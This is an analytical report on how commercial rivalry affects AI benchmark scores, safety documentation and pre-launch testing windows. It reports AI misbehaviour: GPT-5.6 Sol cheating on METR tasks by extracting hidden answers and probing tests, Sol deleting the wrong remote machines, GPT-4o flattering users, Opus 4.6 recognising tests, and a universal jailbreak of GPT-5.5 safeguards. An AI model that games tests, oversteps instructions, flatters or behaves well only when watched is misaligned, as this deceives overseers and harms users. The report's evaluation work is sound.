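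If the safeguards had blocked Fable 5 on the same share of tasks, its 17 percent would amount to about 28 percent of the tasks that weren't blocked. Most of the apparent gain could then come from the new way of handling blocked tasks. This is only a rough guide, since the actual share for Fable 5 may have been different.

Some disagreements between published scores have a more ordinary cause, such as a change to the benchmark. Anthropic reported a score of 75.4 percent for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, while Meta reported 68.3 percent. Anthropic had rerun the test after the benchmark's creators corrected some tasks in August, and it warned that the new results were not comparable with older ones. Meta's lower figure probably comes from the earlier version.

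### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench measures how well a model can fix bugs or make changes that people requested in real open-source projects. The new code must pass the project's own tests. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of these tasks that people had checked for errors, and companies soon made its scores a standard part of their launches.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI abandoned a coding benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI found that some tests rejected correct answers because the model had not guessed a detail such as a function's name. Others checked for behaviour the task never mentioned. The tasks and their solutions had also been on the internet for years, so a model might have seen the answers in training.

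OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, after its audit found that about 30 percent of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. Five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task. By the time of the withdrawal, the best published score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

The top score of 80.3 percent should have raised suspicion. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70 percent, so the top-scoring model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests for some of those tasks may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed or remembered details that the task did not state. Either way, the ten points above 70 were poor evidence of programming skill.

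The companies knew about the risk of memorisation. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI warned about it alongside its SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 in April, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. But they kept publishing the scores, and in September, after OpenAI's retraction, Anthropic put SWE-Bench Pro in the first row of its summary table for Fable 5.1, with a score of 81.2 percent.

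A company can avoid leaked test questions, which models may have memorised, by writing its own test and keeping it secret, as OpenAI did with Expert-SWE. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on it, up from 68.5 percent for the previous model. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how well the test was made, so customers have to take the score on trust.

### Why rankings can survive inflated scores

Two studies from 2019, however, found that years of competition on the same test had not made its results worthless. Both concern older systems, most of which sorted images or made predictions from data.

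In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for most of a decade. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Older models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test than on the original, but they ranked in nearly the same order.

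Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had merely been tuning their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder, and that overfitting (success on a particular test that does not carry over to similar ones) explained little of the fall in scores.

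*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the data, but the winner was whoever scored best on a separate part they never saw. The two sets of scores generally agreed, and the paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

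The size of a test helps to explain why repeated attempts did so little damage to ImageNet. With 50,000 photographs and an accuracy of 75 percent, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Even the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would gain only about 0.6 points. On DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the standard error could be as large as 4 points, so the luckiest of 27 could gain up to 8. That is as large as the gap between Meta's and Anthropic's scores in September, although there is no evidence that Meta chose its DeepSWE score this way. (The real gain would be smaller, because all the versions face the same tasks and some are easy for every version.)

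Researchers trained the older ImageNet models on one set of photographs and tested them on another, but developers train language models on much of the public internet, which may already include the test questions. They can also train the models on tasks similar to those in the test.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, and his colleagues Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner found that on two popular tests, newer language models beat older ones trained with a similar amount of compute. When they gave all the models the same training for each test, the newer models' advantage disappeared, so the original scores had largely reflected differences in preparation.

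Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He, Guanhua Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo later found that different tests rank models much more consistently once every model has had the same preparation.

The AutomationBench figures fit this pattern on a very small scale. Anthropic's and Meta's scores differed by more than 20 points for both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but each company ranked Opus 5 higher. A ranking from one test under one set of conditions deserves more trust than the scores. Launch announcements often lack such a ranking because each company prepares its own model and takes the figures for other models from elsewhere.

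### What rivalry adds to badly designed tests

SWE-bench would have given unreliable scores even to a company with no competitors. Its tests came from real projects, whose programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, and the answers were public from the start. Competition may have shortened the benchmark's useful life by giving several companies a reason to improve on it at once, but nobody has measured by how much.

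Rivalry has a clearer role in the Arena. A rank has value only in comparison with other companies, and the companies responded to one another within days. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model regained the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could hardly have developed and tested a new model in a week, so it was probably testing several versions at once. The site's rules allowed this, and requiring companies to publish every result would have removed much of the advantage.

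The o3 announcement is harder to attribute to a priority race. OpenAI published a score for a model that customers could not use for another four months, which makes more sense if it wanted to appear ahead of its rivals. But it made the announcement on the last day of a planned twelve-day series of product news, so marketing explains the timing at least as well.

Companies do publish unfavorable results. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5 on one programming test and worse than the older Opus 4.8 on Toolathlon. It left both results, and the poor DeepSWE score, out of the summary table in its system card. The table also omits a programming test that Fable 5.1 won, so the omissions were not simply an attempt to hide poor results. Fable 5.1 has the highest score in 9 of the table's 14 rows. Other Anthropic models lead in four rows, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the only competing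 company's model listed, leads in one.

Companies publish these tables in large part to compare their models with competitors' models. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that Muse Spark 1.3 was "very competitive with frontier models", a claim that Meta could support only with figures for other companies' models. Cost is unlikely to stop companies from measuring those figures themselves. In June, one attempt at a DeepSWE task with Fable 5 cost an average of $21.63, so five runs of all 113 tasks would have cost about $12,000.

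Time is a more likely obstacle. OpenAI launched Astra two days after Fable 5.1 came out, which left little time to test Fable 5.1 on dozens of benchmarks. OpenAI could have waited a week or left Fable 5.1 out of its table. If it had waited, the table would have been more reliable but might have left out the next model released.

Short deadlines also reduce the number of independent results. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that testers had time to run the model on their newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, at only one reasoning setting before the July launch. No ARC-AGI-3 results were ready when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September.

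## Safety documents published late, thin or not at all

Customers can check many capability claims themselves once they have a model, but they cannot easily check a claim that the model would not help someone make a biological weapon. For that, they depend on what the developer publishes about its tests. Most of that information is in the system card.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard way to describe a model and its performance. Today's cards also describe dangerous abilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, covers malicious use, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

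Developers use the same results to decide whether to launch a model and with what safeguards. Anthropic explained in its Claude 4 system card why it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard than Claude Sonnet 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying a model. The promise covers only "major deployments", and OpenAI decides which deployments are major.

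### Launch dates and document dates

The table compares launches with the documents that accompanied them. Most document dates refer to the latest update, so an earlier version may have existed.

| Model | Launch | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six-page card in April, fuller report on 27 June |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated 20 August |
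| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card dated the same day, separate safety report that month |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Card dated 19 May, relying mostly on another model's results |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Card dated the same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected partners | Card dated 13 October, full report that month |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Not in Google's index of cards on 23 November |

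Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' abilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. When it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported a week later that Google had still published nothing. After the six-page card came out, Google told Fortune that it would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the next such report would follow the general release of the 2.5 series.

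The delay kept outsiders from judging Google's safety claim while people were already using the model. If Google did test the model before launch, the delay did not make the claim any less reliable.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no report because it was "not a frontier model". xAI could hardly have given the same reason for Grok 4, since its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) claims state-of-the-art performance.

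The most recent Google launches are harder to classify. Argon's first users were a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026), and Google may have briefed them privately. Google announced Carbon, its strongest model, on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and opened it to the public two weeks later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page did not list Carbon on 23 November, but Google may have published Carbon's results elsewhere.

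### What one thin result leaves out

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is nine pages long and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one row of a table. Google found that the model could give accurate and actionable information, but that its instructions for critical stages were not novel or complete enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. Google therefore concluded that the model had not reached the "critical capability level", the point at which it would add seriously to the risk of severe harm.

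To judge that conclusion, a reader needs to know how Google reached it. After consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, and its examples show why the missing details matter.

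In its entry, Google did not identify the tasks, state how many there were or explain how the testers marked them. The number matters because a short test gives an imprecise score. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If testers mark each answer right or wrong, a score near 50 percent on such a test has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Anthropic published no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test required planning or only recall of facts.

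The format of the questions can also change the result. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory procedures. The model had to pick one correct answer from a list, and it scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. The test's creators later recommended a harder format, in which a model must identify every correct answer. Under that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI could not have followed that advice at the time, but its readers would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

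Readers also need a human baseline, the score that people with relevant expertise get on the same test. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so the results looked like a moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three were small enough that they could be due to chance. On at least one test, the comparison favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version.

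A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out the model's ability. The model may have refused to answer, or the testers may have used poor prompts or allowed too few attempts. Google discloses that it tested 3.1 Pro in Deep Think, a mode that gives the model more time to reason, but it does not disclose the prompts, tools, number of attempts or active safeguards.

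Finally, readers need to know what result would have changed the conclusion. Google reports that the model stayed below an "alert threshold" but does not give the threshold. In a better example from McCaslin and colleagues, the developer decides beforehand that a score below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. None of the three reports from 2025 stated concretely what would have disproved its conclusions.

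Some secrecy is justified because detailed questions and answers about weapons could help an attacker. The STREAM standard lets a developer omit sensitive details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them. But the number of questions and the experts' average score would be of little use to an attacker.

Google's entry on AI research in the same table is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a set of research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale adjusted to human performance. In one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Even this entry omits the alert threshold, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to it.

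### A verdict borrowed from another model

Google refers readers who want more detail on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes tests of the previous model. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it went further and based most of its safety conclusions on the results for 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) argues that Flash is unlikely to reach any critical level because 3.1 Pro, the company's most capable model overall, had not reached one. Google did extra testing only for cyberattacks.

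The reasoning is sound if Flash is no better than 3.1 Pro at anything dangerous. But Google advertised Flash as better than 3.1 Pro at real-world coding and agentic tasks, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models' for coding* (2026). The scores in the card support that claim. Flash did worse than 3.1 Pro on two reasoning tests, but it scored 83.6 percent to 3.1 Pro's 78.2 percent on multi-step workflows and 57.9 percent to 43.0 percent on financial analysis.

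These gains do not necessarily make a model more dangerous. Google writes that its assessments found no meaningful increase in the abilities that matter for severe risks, but it does not publish those assessments. When Google announced its plan for one full report per model family in 2025, the policy expert Kevin Bankston pointed out that a model adapted for a special purpose can behave very differently from the one it came from. Google built Flash from Gemini 3 Flash, so it is not even an adaptation of 3.1 Pro.

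Google documented Argon much more fully. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, with about 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those pages cover the kinds of attacker Google considered, tests by outsiders, and whether the model deliberately underperformed.

### What page counts miss

The length of a model card is a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from it. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages in the Claude 4 card, 36 of them on the most severe risks, and 17 pages in an expanded Gemini 2.5 Pro card, eight of them on those risks. Another developer's 22-page technical report contained nothing on safety evaluations.

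Reed and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch. On its best-documented test, the long Claude report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 23 criteria that applied. OpenAI's o3 report satisfied 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The very short Gemini report satisfied at most 5 of 19, so brevity can be a warning sign. But Google gave a margin of error for its virology score, and the other two companies did not. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough to satisfy many of the criteria.

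Reed and colleagues deliberately chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, all written before the STREAM standard existed. Even so, seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in every report on every test. Each of the other 16 was at least partly satisfied by at least one of the three companies, so they could have improved their reports considerably by copying one another.

### Reporting across many developers

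*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.

Reuel and colleagues had both developer and independent results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic evaluation settings, while the independent entries contained 16.6 percent of them on average. Some of this gap may come from how the database was compiled, since settings described only in long documents could have been missed. Most of these results concern general ability, and safety benchmarks were less likely than others to have results only from the developer.

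Missing settings are harder to overlook when published scores disagree. Only 1.8 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues also examined 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same measure. In 94 of these groups, the scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the threshold is not adjusted for the number of questions in a test.

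Safety information is also the part developers most often leave out. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that categories of technical information appeared in more than 90 percent of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual scoring of developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall exaggerates any decline, because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta's score, which appears in both editions, fell from 60 to 31, though the new criteria affected it too. The index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a company could lose points without publishing any less about safety.

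### Laws that require reports

In SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already voluntarily published safety frameworks. But they found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026).

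McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous abilities as a key component of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes emerging rules that also require periodic reports on the catastrophic risks of models that developers use only internally. The paper suggests giving sensitive details privately to regulators such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU AI Office.

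American and European rules seem to have affected what companies publish even before they had to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as the deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who makes the final decision, which are among the details readers most need when a card is thin.

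### How much racing explains

Model cards became more common and longer as launches crowded together, which suggests that rivalry is not the main cause of poor reporting. Free Systems' *Model Cards* collection includes cards for models from all four companies that launched in the first week of September 2026, and the card for one of them, GPT-6 Astra, is about 28,000 words long. The collection also includes a card for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI launched during its "code red".

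OpenAI now also publishes safety documents for minor releases. It published no report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, but in 2026 it published system cards for *GPT-5.5 Instant* and the *GPT-5.6 August Update*. Approaching legal deadlines and stronger models are both plausible reasons for the change, and either could have hidden a harmful effect of competition on safety documentation.

Differences between companies also suggest that rivalry is not the main cause. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on incentives across the industry. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more, perhaps because business customers ask for documents. Among models that anyone can download, *Current Model Cards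 Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety language in a model card depended more on who made the model than on how popular it was.

These comparisons show that companies in the same race can make different choices, but they cannot rule out harm from the race itself, because pressure that lowered every company's standards equally would leave the differences between companies unchanged. A better test would be to score many reports against the STREAM criteria and check whether those published soon after a rival's launch received lower scores.

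McCaslin and colleagues believe that aggressive commercial schedules make errors more likely, partly because testers have so little time. Frequent launches also give companies a reason to reuse old results. Google's index has cards for four successive Flash models, from 3.5 to 3.8, all dated within 15 weeks. Without competitors, Google would have had less reason to launch new versions so often, though it might still have borrowed results for 3.5 Flash because a full assessment is expensive.

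## Safety tests squeezed into the days before a launch

Even a system card published on time is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Developers run most of these tests themselves, but they often let external evaluators try a model before its launch. The developer decides how long evaluators can use the model, and in recent years this testing window has often been about a week.

### How long evaluators get

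Michael Chen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. He used an AI model for the research, spot-checked the results, and quoted a document for each entry. The table combines his list with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and accounts of the GPT-5.5 tests by OpenAI and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The other main evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own.

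| Launch | Model | Evaluator | Time to test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before launch | Chen |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | Chen |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Chen |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | Chen |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | Chen |
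| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Chen |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | Chen |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | 8 days | Chen |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI, SecureBio |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | METR and SecureBio | Not stated in METR's report or SecureBio's summary | METR, SecureBio |

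Chen's list also quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. METR came closest with GPT-5, receiving a first version on 10 July 2025 and sharing preliminary results on 1 August, a span of 17 business days. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, 15 percent of the Code's figure.

An updated model may need less time than a new one. The UK institute had spent eight days testing Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier, and it used that model as a comparison for Opus 4.6. AEF-1, an evaluation standard that Chen also quotes, recommends 20 business days only for "substantially novel systems".

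The windows have not shrunk steadily. METR had three times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5. The big drop came after GPT-4. The seven months listed for GPT-4 run from the start of recruitment, so they overstate how long any one expert had the model. Chen warns that many developers never disclosed a window, so his list may not be typical of the industry.

A short testing window does not always run right up to the launch. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its launch. But evaluators often have a fixed deadline. According to METR's *Evaluation reports* page, it published its findings on o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day each model came out, while its GPT-4o report came 12 weeks after launch. A report on launch day is better for customers, but testers then have to stop in time to write it, whatever they have just found.

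### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Five days before OpenAI launched o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says the report drew on eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports.

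This is unusually direct testimony that fear of rivals shortened safety testing, but the testers were anonymous and each may have seen only part of the process. METR had at least two weeks with o3, so not everyone had "just days".

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* adds that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them, although testers now know better where to look.

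OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had saved time and that the unfinished versions it gave to testers were nearly identical to the final models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated safety policy.

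Automation speeds up tests that consist of fixed questions, since a computer can ask thousands of them in an hour, but it helps less with the parts of testing that need people. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5, looking for ways it might help someone misuse biology, and a script could not have followed up their hunches.

Anthropic's testing windows have been just as short. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz blames the pace of launches, which by early 2026 had left a month or two between models and only days for outside testers. Rivalry is a likely reason for that pace, but labs can still give testers more time. GPT-5 came out in a competitive summer, and OpenAI still gave METR three weeks to test it.

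### What a clean result can prove

If a model does something harmful with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean trials, the true rate may still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a model that handled a million similar requests a day would do the harmful thing about 10,000 times a day.

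Some real rates are much lower than that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, will break the company's rules on harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* calculates from the same document that Sol got around restrictions in ways a user would strongly object to in about one in 400 agentic coding tasks. In one case, Sol could not find the three remote machines a user had told it to delete, so it deleted three others.

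| True rate | Chance that 300 trials reveal it at least once | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 400 | 53% | 1,200 |
| 8.6 in 100,000 | 3% | 35,000 |

Running more trials need not take more days. OpenAI made its harassment forecast by taking old ChatGPT conversations, having the new model write its own last reply to each, and grading those replies automatically. This method is fast enough to make 35,000 trials practical.

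The formula matters more when each trial is slow. The UK institute had GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated attack on a company network ten times. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed it once. If it had failed all ten times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26 percent. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all ten attempts in about a third of such tests.

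The trials also have to resemble conditions after launch. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford says that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's adds that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone do not predict.

### Finding out what a model can do

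A model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities only because the testers did not draw out everything it can do. Drawing this out, which evaluators call elicitation, takes time because it requires repeated attempts with different set-ups.

After six days of testing o1-preview, METR found that the model had done no better than the best public models, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR used only simple tools to test o3 and expected more effort to produce higher scores. The UK institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a short hacking task and 100 million for each simulated network, and the model was still improving at those limits.

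A short testing window tends to lower a model's scores. Low scores make published capability claims too modest, which does little harm, but they also make published safety claims too strong.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

The UK institute used its three days with Opus 4.6 to check whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but cautioned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident of not being caught.

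Opus 4.6 was also good at recognising tests. When shown one real conversation and one simulated by the institute, it identified the simulation 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet its responses mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Increasing the number of trials from 300 to 3,000 would not expose a model that behaves well because it detects the test.

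Apollo Research, which looks for deception and hidden aims in AI models, received a version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second version on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no severe misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time. It gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic wrote in its system card that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

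Apollo's decision kept the published record reliable, because nobody could mistake an unfinished test for a passed one. But the launch went ahead without evidence from a finished test. It is uncertain whether another month would have produced that evidence, since nobody has a dependable way to test a model that recognises when it is being tested.

Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent being in a test, which an outside tester with ordinary access could not do, and then repeated their own checks. Suppressing one of these patterns made the model moderately more willing to go along with harmful requests. But misbehaviour stayed close to zero in three tests for blackmail, framing people for crimes and sabotaging research.

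### GPT-5.5 and the safeguards that nobody rechecked

In April 2026 the UK institute needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past its safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times and sent the institute a new version to check, but a configuration fault in that version kept the institute from confirming that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched the model anyway and disclosed the problem in its system card.

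Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair had worked. Other outside testers had attacked the safeguards, and the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had confirmed. That gave OpenAI some evidence, but weaker evidence than a second attempt by the people who broke the safeguards in six hours, because safeguards that block known attacks may still fail against new ones.

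More time would very probably have made this claim more reliable. The institute had the skill and a method that had worked, and lacked only a correctly configured model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic released its latest model, so it had a motive to hurry, though no public evidence ties its decision to Anthropic's release.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Sometimes testers notice a problem and the company launches anyway. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

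OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). One of several changes in training had rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured flattery. The company released the new version because of the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

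Running the same tests for longer would have produced more good scores. OpenAI needed to pause, perhaps for a week or two, to build a test for what made its testers uneasy. It has not said that a competitor influenced the timing, and a company without competitors could also have trusted its user ratings too much. OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because millions of people could see the flattery for themselves.

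### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests checked.

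| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

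More days with the model would have narrowed the ranges but not settled which row to believe. To settle that, METR would need tasks whose answers a model cannot access, and probably clearer instructions, because it suspects that a task's wording affects how often models cheat. Evaluators have to do this work between launches, so a fast succession of models leaves them less time for it, even if each testing window is generous.

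METR also took some reassurance from the visible misbehaviour, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught Sol cheating and hiding it, the monitoring would probably also catch something worse. A future model that seemed better behaved might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR says testers cannot rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

Readers also have to consider how independent the report is, because OpenAI reviewed it before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but it warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

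### Safety policies that mention rivals

Rivalry can also affect the safeguards a company requires before a launch. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that its spokesperson had cited to Obsolete, and launched o3 under it the next day. A new clause in the framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

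OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the danger to the world, so its own safeguards could prevent less of it. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its 2023 promise to pause the training of more powerful models, whatever other companies did, if its safety measures fell behind. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

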